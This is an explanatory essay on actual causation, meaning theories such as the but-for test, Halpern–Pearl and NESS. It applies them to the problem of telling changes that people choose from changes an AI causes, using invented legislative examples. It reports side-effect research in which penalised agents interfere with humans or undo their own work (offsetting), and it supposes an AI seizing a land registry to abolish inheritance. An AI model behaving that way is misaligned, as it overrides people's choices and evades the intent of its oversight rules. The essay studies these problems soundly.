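# Actual causation and societal change: telling what people initiated from what an AI caused

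## The question, and the causal models needed to state it

Actual causation is the relation between a particular event and what caused it, such as a forest fire and the match somebody dropped, or a crash and the driver who was texting. Attempts to define it go back to Aristotle. *Actual Causality*, Halpern's survey of the field, dates the modern view to Hume in 1748. It credits the philosopher David Lewis, in 1973, with the turn to counterfactuals (statements about what would have happened otherwise), and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in 2000, with equations that capture them. Lawyers need the concept to settle who pays for an accident, and historians and scientists also use it.

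A newer use concerns societal change, meaning a lasting change in a society's laws, institutions, customs or values. Suppose a very powerful AI operates under a rule to leave humanity free to change course. The rule has to restrict the changes that the AI brings about while letting people go on changing their laws and customs. Whoever writes it therefore needs a way to tell changes that people started and chose (human-initiated changes) from changes that the AI caused. Almost nobody has written on this question. Theories of actual causation were developed with examples such as fires, broken bottles and lawsuits, and how well they apply to laws and customs is an open question.

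### Why the line matters

The simplest rule for an AI would be to keep society as it is, but that would give it a reason to stop people from changing society. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) describes this problem in research on side effects, the unwanted changes an AI makes on the way to its goal. The paper compares ways of penalising an agent for its impact, each of which measures the actual state of the world against a baseline. If the baseline is the state in which the agent started, irreversible changes that other people make also count against the agent, so it has a reason to prevent them. In a small simulated world called Sushi, penalties with this baseline led the agent to interfere, while an agent with no penalty did well. In a country, an agent penalised this way would try to keep the laws as they were on its first day.

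The same paper discusses another choice, the inaction baseline, which is the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing throughout. Changes that other people would have made anyway are then present in both the actual state and the baseline, so they don't count as differences. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) gives an example in which a human walks into a room containing an agent and a vase, and knocks the vase over one time in ten. The agent should not interfere when the human is going to knock the vase over, and should not break it when the human is not. The comparison has to be with what would have happened on this particular visit, because an average over all possible visits mixes those on which the vase was going to fall with those on which it was not.

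It is at least clear whose arm hit the vase. But when legislators pass a law after an AI has advised them, both the advice and the votes are part of the law's history, and there is no obvious way to separate their effects.

Rules of roughly this kind already exist. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), in which the company Anthropic describes the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models, has a passage on the structures in society that support good public discourse, decision-making and self-government. Anthropic's main concern there is that Claude should not actively take part in undermining them. Its absolute prohibitions are similar. They restrict Claude's own actions and are not goals for Claude to promote, so Claude must never assist a bioweapons attack but is not required to prevent every such attack. Such rules depend on distinguishing what the AI does from what other people do,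 and this distinction matters more as more of public life runs through AI systems.

### General causation and actual causation

Halpern gives "Smoking causes cancer" as an example of general causation, or type causation, and "Willard's thirty years of smoking caused his cancer" as an example of actual causation. Kacianka and Pretschner (2021) draw the same distinction in *Designing Accountable Systems*. Texting while driving causes accidents, with some probability, but whether Alice caused this crash is a further question. They want that question to have a clear answer after the fact, because nobody can hold a system or a person to account without one.

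In societal change, the general claim would be that AI advice tends to shift votes. The claim of actual causation would be that the AI's advice caused a certain country to abolish inheritance in a certain year. Neither claim implies the other. An AI that sways only one legislator in a hundred may have swayed the one whose vote decided the outcome. Advice from a far more persuasive AI may have made no difference because the legislators had already made up their minds.

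A working rule needs both kinds of knowledge, because an AI deciding whether to speak must look forward, using general knowledge and a forecast of the case at hand, while an auditor must look back and ask about the actual cause. Kacianka and Pretschner assume that a good model for looking forward is also a good model for looking back. This is plausible for a car, which its makers can test thousands of times, but less plausible for a legislature, which never takes the same vote twice under the same conditions.

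### Cause, responsibility, blame and control

A cause of an outcome may bear little responsibility for it and no blame. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) defines the two notions separately. A cause's degree of responsibility is a number that shrinks as more has to change before the outcome depends on that cause. An agent's degree of blame is the responsibility it should have expected to bear, given what it knew or ought to have known. A doctor whose drug kills a patient is a cause of the death and may be fully responsible for it, but perhaps deserves no blame if he had no idea that the drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure.

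Their firing squad example separates the notions more sharply. Ten excellent marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle holds live bullets. The rest hold blanks, and no marksman knows which rifle is which. Only the man with the live bullets caused the death, so his degree of responsibility is 1 and everyone else's is 0, yet each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. An AI could likewise be a cause with little blame, if it publishes a dry summary of tax law with no reason to think that any legislator will read it, and the summary tips a vote. It could also carry blame without causing anything, much like the marksmen with blanks, if it tries to sway the vote and reaches nobody.

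None of this amounts to moral judgement, and Chockler and Halpern do not claim that it does. Their definitions leave out the agent's intentions and alternatives. Chockler and Halpern have no doubt that Truman was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but whether the act was reprehensible also depends on what else he could have done.

Control is different again, because controlling an outcome means being able to bring it about or stop it, whether or not one ever does. Forethought's essay *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse after a set period, for instance 20 years, unless people reauthorise them. An expiry clause gives people a chance to drop a law, whoever caused it. But an AI may also advise on the renewal, which again raises the question of whether people or the AI caused the outcome.

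Everyday judgement is a poor guide here because it conflates these notions. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants compared a user with an AI that hacks bank accounts. They judged the user more causal when the user had dictated both the goal and the method, and the AI more causal when the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack. Their judgements followed intention, which most formal definitions of cause leave out. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* separates more of these notions. Its list of factors that affect the weight of a potential harm has separate entries for the counterfactual impact of Claude's action, whether Claude is the proximate cause or only helped a human who did the harm, and how much Claude is responsible. Anthropic leaves it to judgement how to combine them.

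### Variables, equations and interventions

Comparing theories of causation requires a description of the case that does not already favour one of them. The usual choice is a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2018) gives a full account.

Take one AI adviser and one legislator. Let A = 1 if the adviser recommends a law, and A = 0 if not. Let V = 1 if the legislator votes yes, and V = 0 if she votes no. Behind these stand two facts that the model takes as given: whether conditions are such that the adviser will recommend the law (a = 1 or a = 0), and the legislator's disposition d, which is "yes", "no" or "follow". The equations are:

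- A = a
- V = 1 if d is "yes"; V = 0 if d is "no"; V = A if d is "follow"

The variables A and V are endogenous, which means that the model has an equation for each. The background facts a and d are exogenous: their values come from outside. A particular setting of the exogenous variables is a context. Once the context is fixed, the equations can be solved one after another and every variable has exactly one value. Chance needs no special treatment at this stage, since whatever decides between two possible outcomes can go into the context. (The vase works the same way. To ask about this visit, and not about visits on average, is to fix the context.)

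The equals sign assigns the value on the right to the variable on the left, as in a computer program. To intervene on a variable, we replace its equation with a chosen value and leave the other equations unchanged. Suppose the adviser recommends the law and the legislator is a follower, so that A = 1 and V = 1. If we set A to 0, V becomes 0. If we instead set V to 0, as if someone had locked her out of the chamber, A stays at 1 because its equation doesn't refer to V. In the standard notation, [A ← 0](V = 0) means that V is 0 after an intervention that sets A to 0.

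If her disposition were "yes" instead of "follow", the minutes of the meeting would still show a recommendation followed by a yes vote. But [A ← 0](V = 1) would now hold. The two contexts differ in how she would have voted without advice. Since that vote never happened, no record of events contains it, however complete, and every theory that relies on counterfactuals has to get it from another source.

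Halpern argues that using a causal model to define actual causes is not circular, because the model's equations express only the effects of interventions. Two people can agree on all of those effects and still disagree about what caused the yes vote, and a definition of actual causation is supposed to settle that disagreement. He also accepts that what counts as a cause depends on the model, and that there need not be a single right model. If a model of Sam's lung cancer has no variable for smoking, smoking cannot be a cause in it. He considers this dependence on the model an advantage, since it shifts the argument to which model fits the world better.

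### The assembly and the inheritance law

In an invented example, an assembly of 11 members votes on a law L that abolishes inheritance. Each member i has a vote Vi, and L = 1 (the law passes) if V1 + V2 + … + V11 is at least 6, and L = 0 otherwise. An AI adviser recommends the law, so A = 1. Some members would vote yes with or without the recommendation, some would vote yes only with it, and some would vote no either way.

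In the *persuaded majority*, four members are in favour regardless of the advice and five follow it. In the *settled majority*, seven are in favour regardless and the remaining four follow the advice. The third case, *two drafts*, has different variables. D = 1 if the AI's draft is tabled, and C = 1 if a human commission tables its own draft, which has the same text. The commission is ready to table its draft a week later, but does so only if the AI's has not been tabled. The assembly passes whichever draft is tabled first.

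| Case | Equations | What happens | With the AI's act set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuaded majority | V1 to V4 = 1; V5 to V9 = A; V10 and V11 = 0 | A = 1, vote 9–2, L = 1 | vote 4–7, L = 0 |
| Settled majority | V1 to V7 = 1; V8 to V11 = A | A = 1, vote 11–0, L = 1 | vote 7–4, L = 1 |
| Two drafts | C = 1 − D; L = max(D, C) | D = 1, C = 0, L = 1 | C = 1, L = 1, a week later |

The expression max(D, C) is the larger of the two values, so the law passes if either draft reaches the assembly. L records whether the law passes, but not the week.

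These small models leave out things that matter in a real society. They take the members' dispositions as given, but *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that people learn and form habits in a world that already contains AI, so the human abilities an AI meets at its next deployment are partly a product of its earlier deployments. If members V1 to V4 went to school with AI tutors, their support is independent of this recommendation but perhaps not of AI. A modeller could add a variable for the tutoring and let the dispositions depend on it. Halpern illustrates the problem with a traffic accident, which an engineer blames on the road design, a mechanic on the brakes, a sociologist on the pub near the highway and a psychologist on the driver's depression. All four answers are reasonable, but each expert takes different things as given.

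The adviser and the members may also learn from each other, but Halpern restricts his account to acyclic models, in which no variable affects itself through others. He notes that choosing different variables often removes such a feedback loop. Here, we could date the variables, so that last year's votes affect this year's advice, which affects next year's votes. The model would then be much larger, with many more equations to defend.

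### Five positions

There are five competing positions on whose change the inheritance law is. The first is the but-for test, on which the change is the AI's if the law would not have passed without the AI's act. The second, which includes the Halpern–Pearl definitions and their sufficient-set rivals, can also count an act that was not needed. The Halpern–Pearl definitions count it if it made a difference once suitable other facts were held fixed or altered, and the sufficient-set accounts count it if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was enough for the law. The third replaces the yes-or-no answer with a degree of responsibility, meaning how much of the change was the AI's. The fourth, which has roots in legal doctrine, is that the change is the members' if they vote freely and with the relevant information, because their choice then breaks the causal chain leading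 back to the AI. The fifth is the sceptical view that people and AI will both be among the causes of almost any large change, so the two kinds of change have to be distinguished by something other than causation, such as which kinds of influence people are willing to accept.

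## The but-for test: would the change have happened without the AI?

Under the but-for test, an event caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. In causal-model notation, the AI's recommendation is a but-for cause of the inheritance law if A = 1, L = 1 and [A ← 0](L = 0).

Lawyers also call this the *sine qua non* test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, it is by far the dominant explicit test in Anglo-American tort and criminal law for whether a defendant's act in fact caused a harm. It is appealing because it checks whether the act made a difference to what happened, which people care about when they explain events and when they assign responsibility. The law punishes those who cause harm more severely than those who only try to, so courts have reason to ask whether the harm would have happened anyway.

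Similar reasons support using the but-for test in a rule that AI must leave humanity free to change course. People who fear that an AI is steering their society want to know whether their laws and customs would have been different without it. An AI that translates a bill has not steered society if the bill would have passed untranslated. The test also doesn't require anyone to settle hard questions such as whether the AI meant to influence the legislators or whether they voted freely.

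### Which "without"?

The but-for test does not specify what would have happened instead of the act. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a defendant negligently destroys a life preserver, and a sailor drowns because he doesn't have one. Without her act, the life preserver might have been there to save him, or heavy seas might have destroyed it. The test gives a definite answer only if the people applying it assume the same alternative.

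The but-for test can compare what an AI did with at least three alternatives: it stays silent on this matter, somebody switches it off, or nobody ever builds it. The result can depend on which alternative we choose, as two invented additions to the persuaded majority example show. First, if the adviser is out of service, the assembly calls in a panel of economists, who also recommend the law, and members V5 to V9 follow them instead. Second, members V1 to V4 oppose inheritance only because of lessons the same AI gave them years ago.

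| What we take away | What happens instead | Vote | Is the AI a but-for cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recommendation | The AI is running but silent, and nobody calls the economists | 4–7 | Yes |
| The AI, from the morning of the debate | The economists recommend the law and V5 to V9 follow them | 9–2 | No |
| The AI, from the beginning | V5 to V9 follow the economists, but V1 to V4 never had the lessons and vote no | 5–6 | Yes |

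An adviser deciding whether to speak needs the first comparison. A government deciding whether to shut the adviser down needs the second, and a historian of the country's relations with AI may want the third. Anyone who disputes a verdict could switch to a more convenient comparison if the rule specified only "without the AI."

A world where an AI never acts may differ from a world without the AI. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, note that an agent's mere presence can influence its environment. For instance, legislators might draft a law carelessly because they expect an AI to sort out the ambiguities later.

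### The same comparison in reinforcement learning

Research on side effects turned the but-for comparison into a number. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to act so as to collect reward. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* subtracts a penalty from that reward at each step:

reward for the task − β · d(actual state; baseline state)

Here d measures how far the actual state departs from the baseline, and β sets how much the departure counts. The baseline is the "without". One of the measures, relative reachability, is the average over all states s of

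max(R(baseline; s) − R(actual; s), 0)

where R(x; s) is, in the simplest version, the highest probability with which the agent could ever get from x to s. If the agent breaks a vase, it can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole, and the penalty rises accordingly.

In the Sushi environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry human, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there just as quickly whether or not it pushes the dish off the belt. With the starting state as the baseline, agents penalized using relative reachability took the dish off the belt. So did agents penalized using attainable utility, which is based on how well the agent can still pursue various other goals. Both scored 0 for performance, where 1 is best, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. A cruder penalty, for being unable to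 return to the starting state, did not cause interference, but only because the agent could never return to that state, so the penalty was at its maximum whatever the agent did.

The inaction baseline prevents the interference, because the human would have eaten the sushi anyway. With this baseline, all the penalties gave nearly the best possible behaviour.

The Vase environment exposes a different fault called offsetting, in which an agent undoes the results of its own work to bring the world closer to what it would have been without the agent. A belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase is a departure from the baseline. With several of the penalties, the agent took the vase off, collected its points and put the vase back on the belt to break.

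Offsetting would be worse in a country than on a conveyor belt. Suppose an AI's task is to help an assembly abolish inheritance, and the law would have failed without the AI's help. Once the law passes, a penalty for departing from the no-AI world gives the AI a reason to get inheritance restored. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) warn that reversing changes made long ago may do severe harm, because people may have made decisions that depend on those changes.

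The stepwise version compares the actual state with the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action, with everything before that unchanged. The agent is penalized for each change once, when it makes it, and gains nothing by undoing it later. All the penalties with this baseline did well in the Vase environment. Comparing only the current states would miss delayed effects, though. When an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase has not broken yet, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. The penalty is therefore based on simulating what would follow from each state if the agent stayed idle, and comparing the results.

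In the stepwise baseline for the inheritance law, the assembly has its actual members, with all the lessons they have had, but the adviser says nothing today. This baseline specifies what "without the AI" means, but it may miss influence that builds up slowly. Perhaps no single lesson was needed to turn V1 against inheritance, but the lessons together were. Each lesson would then count as harmless when the AI gave it, and later baselines would include its effect.

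Later work found another problem with the stepwise version. Lindner and colleagues cite an example from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* in which an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind may then knock over a vase. The agent should shut the door behind it, but the stepwise version penalizes it for the vase when it opens the door and then gives it no incentive to prevent the damage. They concluded that offsetting was still unsolved, since the existing baselines either prevented all offsetting or allowed harmful offsetting along with the useful kind. Naiff and Goel's compromise is to let the agent undo its effects within a short window.

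Doing nothing can also be a poor standard. An agent driving on a winding road will crash if it does nothing, so a comparison with inaction lets it spill coffee all over the car without penalty. Similarly, if a country's tax office is run by an AI, and the state would be left without money if the AI did nothing for a week, then the AI could do a great deal of damage that this comparison would count as no effect.

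### The verdicts on the assembly

Once we agree that the alternative is the AI staying silent on this matter, the test gives a definite answer in all three assembly cases. In the persuaded majority case, the law passes 9–2 with the AI's recommendation and fails 4–7 without it, so the AI is a but-for cause. No single voter is a but-for cause, because the law would still pass 8–3 if any one of the nine supporters changed sides. The nine together are a but-for cause, and so are any four of them, because the law would fail 5–6 if those four changed sides.

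The AI passes the test, though no single member does, because its one act changed five votes. That seems a poor reason to attribute the law to the AI rather than to the members. If we allow groups of members as causes, both the AI and the members pass, and we can't use the test to decide whose change it was.

In the settled-majority case, the law passes 11–0 with the AI's advice and 7–4 without it, so the AI is not a but-for cause. This seems right, since the four voters it persuaded only enlarged an existing majority. But no individual voter is a but-for cause either, because defeating the law would take six defections, and one would only change the vote to 10–1.

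The result is stranger for the two drafts, where neither drafter is a but-for cause of the law, although the assembly voted on the AI's text. Without the AI's draft, the commission would have submitted its own a week later and the law would still have passed. Without the commission, the AI's draft would have passed as it actually did.

Lawyers know both patterns from cases about fires. If two fires join and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, neither was necessary, so the test implies that neither caused the loss. Courts uniformly reject that conclusion, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Lewis said he was unsure about such cases. If one fire destroys the house before the other arrives, courts treat the first as the cause. The Halpern–Pearl and sufficient-set definitions are attempts to repair the test for cases like these.

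Redundancy matters more when there are many AIs. Suppose two companies' advisers both recommend the law to the persuaded majority, and either recommendation is enough for the five followers. Each company can then truthfully say that the law would have passed without its adviser. An overseer can instead ask what would have happened without both advisers, in which case the law would have failed 4–7, but then has to decide which AIs to consider together.

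### Changes that were coming anyway

Much of the evidence on how often a change would have happened without its actual cause comes from science and technology. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's short summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they argued that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor.

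In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton went further, proposing that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that appear to have had only one discoverer (quoted in the blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science*). The historian John Hedley Brooke illustrates the idea by saying that if Darwin had not arrived at natural selection first, someone else would have, and Alfred Wallace almost did. On this view, Darwin is not a but-for cause of the theory of natural selection, though he may be a but-for cause of its timing.

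Merton still thought individual discoverers were important. In his view, a scientific genius does the work of a considerable number of lesser scientists, who would between them have made the same discoveries eventually. A very powerful AI would be an extreme case. It might make in one year the discoveries that would have taken a whole profession fifty. If people would eventually have made all of them, the AI would not be a cause of any of them under the but-for test.

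There are two reasons to doubt that backups are so reliable. First, Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, says that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that are still poorly identified. Historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others were working on it, and if funders cut that number in the name of efficiency, the discovery may no longer be inevitable. Second, an AI could itself cause the backups to disappear. If the human commission disbands because the AI's drafts are always ready first, nobody has a second draft, and the AI becomes a but-for cause of laws that people would once have drafted without it. We would see this by asking what would happen if the AI fell silent today, but not by asking what would have happened if it had never existed.

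The other doubt is about how often people make the same discovery independently. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, points out that lists of such cases show only that they can happen. Studies that also count discoveries made only once suggest a rate of about 2 to 3% for academic papers and a far lower one for patents. Suppose a project takes a year, and after one researcher drops it, the chance that somebody else publishes the idea stays at 2 to 3% a year. The chance that nobody publishes it within 20 years is then between 0.97²⁰ and 0.98²⁰, or 54% to 67%. This rough calculation treats all ideas alike, though Clancy finds that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big. It also concerns papers, not laws. Still, it is reason enough not to assume that people would soon have made any given change themselves.

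If people would have made the same change later without the AI, the AI certainly caused it to happen sooner, but it may not have caused the change itself. Everyone dies eventually, so a killer only brings a death forward, but nobody accepts that as a defence. Yet if an AI proposes a draft law a week before people would have proposed the same one, it seems pedantic to say the AI caused the law.

The answer depends on how much sooner the change happened with the AI, and we can build this gap into the test. Let t be the date of the change and u the date on which it would have happened without the AI, and choose a period h. The AI counts as a but-for cause if u is later than t + h, meaning that without the AI, people would still not have made the change by t + h. In the two drafts the gap is seven days, so the AI is a cause if h is one day but not if h is a month. The theory of causation doesn't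 determine how large h should be. For a rule about human freedom, a natural limit is the time over which people can still change their minds. If the gap were fifty years, a different generation would be making the decision.

A long gap also makes it less likely that the change would have been the same. Clancy describes research on the First World War, which largely cut scientists on the two sides off from each other. The titles of the two sides' papers grew less alike in each year of the war, which suggests that discoveries don't simply come in a fixed order. A society with the AI and the same society without it might diverge in a similar way, and the inheritance law that people would have reached after fifty years could differ from the one they got.

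Using the test alone has a more serious problem. Suppose that instead of advising the assembly, the AI seizes control of the land registry and abolishes inheritance itself, a week before the members were going to vote for abolition. The law ends up the same as it would have been, so on any sensible choice of h the AI is not a but-for cause of the abolition. But the AI made the change before the members could, and a rule meant to protect people's freedom to choose has to treat its action as a violation.

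### How finely to describe the change

All these verdicts take the outcome to be "inheritance is abolished". A more detailed description changes them. If the outcome is "the law passes 11–0", the AI becomes a but-for cause in the settled-majority case, because the vote would have been 7–4 without it. Each of the eleven members also becomes a but-for cause. If the outcome is "the law passes this week", the AI becomes a but-for cause in the two-drafts case.

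Some lawyers have recommended handling redundant causes by asking whether the harm would have occurred exactly as it did without the defendant's act. The commentary to the Model Penal Code, an influential American model for criminal statutes, uses this test. Two fires burn a house a little differently from one, so each fire passes. The drawback is that nearly everything else passes the test too.

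Lewis discussed the problem in a 1986 postscript to his paper *Causation*. He called an event fragile to the extent that it could not have happened at another time or in another manner. In his example, a man eats a large dinner and then some poisoned chocolates. The full stomach slows the poison, which slightly changes when and how he dies. If his death is extremely fragile, the dinner is one of its causes, which Lewis thought plainly wrong. By the same reasoning, a clerk who delays the inheritance vote by ten minutes would be a cause of the law.

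Courts compromise by counting something as a cause only if it made the effect happen earlier. In the assembly examples, the AI in the two drafts counts as a cause because it brought the law forward by a week, while the AI in the settled majority does not, because it changed only the margin. But an AI that persuaded the assembly to wait ten years would not count as a cause of the law's eventual passage, though it would have caused the delay.

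Designers of side-effect penalties also have to choose a level of detail. Naiff and Goel describe a proposal to track billions of features of the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange, while ignoring details as fine as the positions of atoms. For societal change, the equivalent would be a list of the features that matter, such as who may inherit or vote, and someone has to draw up that list before anyone can apply the but-for test.

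### Too many causes

Even when the change is described coarsely, the test counts almost everything upstream of it as a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the defeat of the Spanish Armada as an example. The oxygen in the air over England, the timber in Scotland and Henry VIII's obesity were all probably necessary for it, and if absences count, so was the absence of Martian spaceships.

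In the persuaded majority example, if nothing would have taken the adviser's place, the engineers who built it and the investors who paid them are also but-for causes of the law. By the same test, then, the law is both the AI's doing and a human one. Anyone who wants to use the test to separate the two needs a reason from outside it to exclude the engineers and investors.

The but-for test also picks out trivial acts. Naiff and Goel suggest that lifting a finger can affect the weather and delay a conception by seconds, so that a different person is born. An AI that adjusts traffic lights will constantly change who is born, and some of those people will become legislators. After a few decades, almost every law would have some act of the AI among its but-for causes, so a rule against causing societal change would forbid the AI to do anything. Naiff and Goel therefore want a measure of impact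 to count only effects an agent can predict.

Once cause in fact is established, courts also require proximate cause. Proximate cause is less clearly defined, but it excludes, among other things, harms that follow by coincidence. If a railway negligently delays a train and a flood hits it much later and much further down the line, the damage would not have happened without the delay, but the railway is not liable.

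Another filter applies the but-for test only to the part of the act that was wrong. In one case, a speeding train reached a spot just as a tree was falling there. The collision depended on the train's exact speed but not on the fact that it was speeding, since an even faster train would have escaped too. A rule for AI could use the same test. If the adviser exaggerated how much revenue the law would raise, we can ask whether the five followers would have voted yes on an accurate figure. If they would have, the exaggeration is not a but-for cause of the law, though the recommendation still is.

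## Halpern–Pearl and sufficient-set definitions: causes that were not needed

The two drafts are a case of preemption, in which one cause produces the outcome first and a backup would have produced it otherwise. The settled majority is a case of overdetermination, in which several causes operate at once and fewer would have been enough. The but-for test misses causes in both cases, and the Halpern–Pearl and sufficient-set definitions are meant to identify them.

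### Holding facts fixed

The usual example of preemption has two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's aim was just as good and the bottle would have shattered without her, so her throw is not a but-for cause. Yet most people think that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't. Halpern (2015) observes in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* that people defend this judgement by pointing to what actually happened: her rock hit the bottle and his did not. On the definition he builds from this, X = x is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions.

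- AC1: X = x and the outcome both actually happened.
- AC2: There is another value x′ of X, and a set W of other variables with actual values w, such that the outcome does not happen after the intervention [X ← x′, W ← w].
- AC3: X is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

AC2 relaxes the but-for test by letting us hold any other variables at their actual values before checking whether the outcome depends on X. If we hold none of them fixed, this is the ordinary but-for test, so every but-for cause is also a Halpern–Pearl cause. X can be a single event or several together. If it is several, the whole group is the cause, and Halpern calls each member part of a cause. AC3 keeps irrelevant events out of such groups. Without it, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also be a cause.

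For the bottle, let ST and BT be 1 if Suzy and Billy throw, SH and BH be 1 if their rocks hit the intact bottle, and BS be 1 if it shatters. The equations are:

- SH = ST
- BH = 1 if BT = 1 and SH = 0; otherwise BH = 0
- BS = max(SH, BH)

Both children throw (ST = 1, BT = 1). Suzy's rock hits the bottle (SH = 1), Billy's does not (BH = 0), and the bottle shatters (BS = 1). If we freeze BH at 0 and set ST to 0, neither rock hits and the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. No choice of variables to freeze makes Billy's throw a cause. If we set BT to 0, Suzy's rock still breaks the bottle, and we can't freeze SH at 0 because its actual value is 1. The model needs SH and BH because the two children would be interchangeable if it included only the throws and the shattering.

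Halpern doesn't discuss rival drafts of a law, but the same steps work for them, with the commission in Billy's place. Let R = 1 if the commission has a draft ready, so that C = 1 if R = 1 and D = 0. In fact D = 1, R = 1, C = 0 and L = 1. We freeze C at 0, since the commission never tabled its text, and set D to 0. No draft reaches the assembly and the law fails, so the AI's draft is a cause of the law. The commission's readiness is not a cause, because the AI's draft still passes when we set R to 0, whatever else we freeze. Philosophers call Billy's case late preemption, because his rock was already in the air, and the commission's case early preemption, because it was still waiting to see whether its draft was needed. The calculation is the same for both.

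Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, admit that freezing facts seems somewhat ad hoc at first, and defend it with an example about loans. Suppose that an applicant's gender affects a loan decision both through salary and through how reliable the lender thinks men and women are. To find the effect through salary alone, we freeze the lender's opinion of the applicant's reliability and vary gender. An overseer could try the same with political advice. If an adviser influenced members partly through its revenue figures and partly through its reputation, freezing each member's trust in the adviser would show the effect of the figures.

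### From the 2001 definition to the 2015 one

The 2015 definition, which Halpern calls the modified one, is the third version. The original version of 2001 and the updated version of 2005 also allow contingencies in which other variables take values they never had. To show that Suzy's throw is a cause, we may suppose that Billy did not throw, and then the bottle shatters only if Suzy throws. Without some further condition the same argument would convict Billy, since we could equally suppose that Suzy did not throw. Halpern and Pearl therefore added a test of sufficiency. If W is the set of variables we alter and w their new values, the original version requires both of these:

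- [X ← x′, W ← w](the outcome does not happen)
- [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z](the outcome happens), for every set Z′ of the remaining variables that we return to their actual values z

Billy's throw fails the sufficiency test. If he throws and Suzy does not, but we reset BH to its actual value of 0, his rock doesn't hit and the bottle survives.

The 2005 update answered a counterexample by Hopkins and Pearl. A prisoner dies if a loader loads the first gunman's gun and the first gunman shoots, or if a second gunman loads and fires his own gun. The loader loads the first gun, but the first gunman doesn't shoot, and the second gunman kills the prisoner. Under the original definition, loading the first gun is a cause of the death, because the death would have depended on it if the first gunman had fired and the second had not. The updated definition requires the sufficiency test to hold even when we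 make only some of the changes in W. If we stop the second gunman and the first still doesn't shoot, the prisoner lives even though the first gun is loaded, so loading it is no longer a cause.

The modified version uses only actual values, so it needs no test of sufficiency, and it makes causes easier to compute. It is also stricter. Halpern proves that any part of a cause on the modified version is a cause by itself on both older versions, but the reverse doesn't hold. When a candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2, the older versions count all 17 supporters as causes of the victory, and neither opponent. If a third candidate stands and gets no votes, the two opponents become causes too, because if enough supporters had defected to the third candidate, one opponent's vote for him would have produced a tie. Likewise, if an assembly voted to abolish inheritance rather than keep it or adopt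 a compromise that nobody voted for, the members who voted to keep it could be causes of its abolition on the older versions, but not on the modified one.

Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one. He hopes at most to show that a definition is useful, and he supports his own with its results on a long series of examples.

### More votes than the law needed

The modified version differs most visibly from the older ones on overdetermination. Suppose lightning and an arsonist's match both reach a dry forest, and either would have burned it down. On the older versions, each is a cause. On the modified version, the cause is the pair, because the forest survives only if both are absent. If the wood is so wet that the fire needs both, each is a cause by itself on the modified version too, so it distinguishes two situations that the older versions treat alike.

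In the settled majority, the law still passes 7–4 if we set A to 0. If we also set V1 and V2 to 0, it fails 5–6. No two of these three changes are enough, so A = 1, V1 = 1 and V2 = 1 form a joint cause that includes the AI's advice. Any two of the seven members who did not need the advice can replace V1 and V2, so there are 21 joint causes that include it. Any six of the yes votes also form a joint cause, which adds another 462. Under the older versions of the definition, the AI's advice is a cause by itself, and so is every vote.

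The idea of a joint cause also applies to the two companies whose advisers each persuaded the same five followers. Neither recommendation is a but-for cause of the law, but together they are a cause under the modified definition, so neither company can claim that it played no part.

That result depends on which variables the model contains. In one of Halpern's models of the forest fire, an extra variable is 1 if the match falls and lightning does not strike, and the forest burns if lightning strikes or the extra variable is 1. The forest burns in the same circumstances as before. But if we freeze the extra variable at its actual value of 0 and remove the lightning, the forest now survives, so the lightning becomes a cause by itself and the match is no longer even part of one. Halpern thinks this is a merit, since somebody who builds such a model cares only whether the fire was due to lightning.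 But it also means that either of the two companies could avoid being counted as a cause by hiring a modeller whose variables single out the other. A modeller could also make the AI's advice a full cause in the settled majority by using separate variables for the law passing with the followers' votes and passing without them.

### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

Legal theory has its own fix, the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"), which Richard Wright developed from work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, quotes Wright's version, which says that a condition was a cause if it belonged to a set of existing conditions that was sufficient for the outcome and would not have been sufficient without it. When two fires join and destroy a house, each passes the test because it is a sufficient set by itself,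 even though the other fire would also have been enough.

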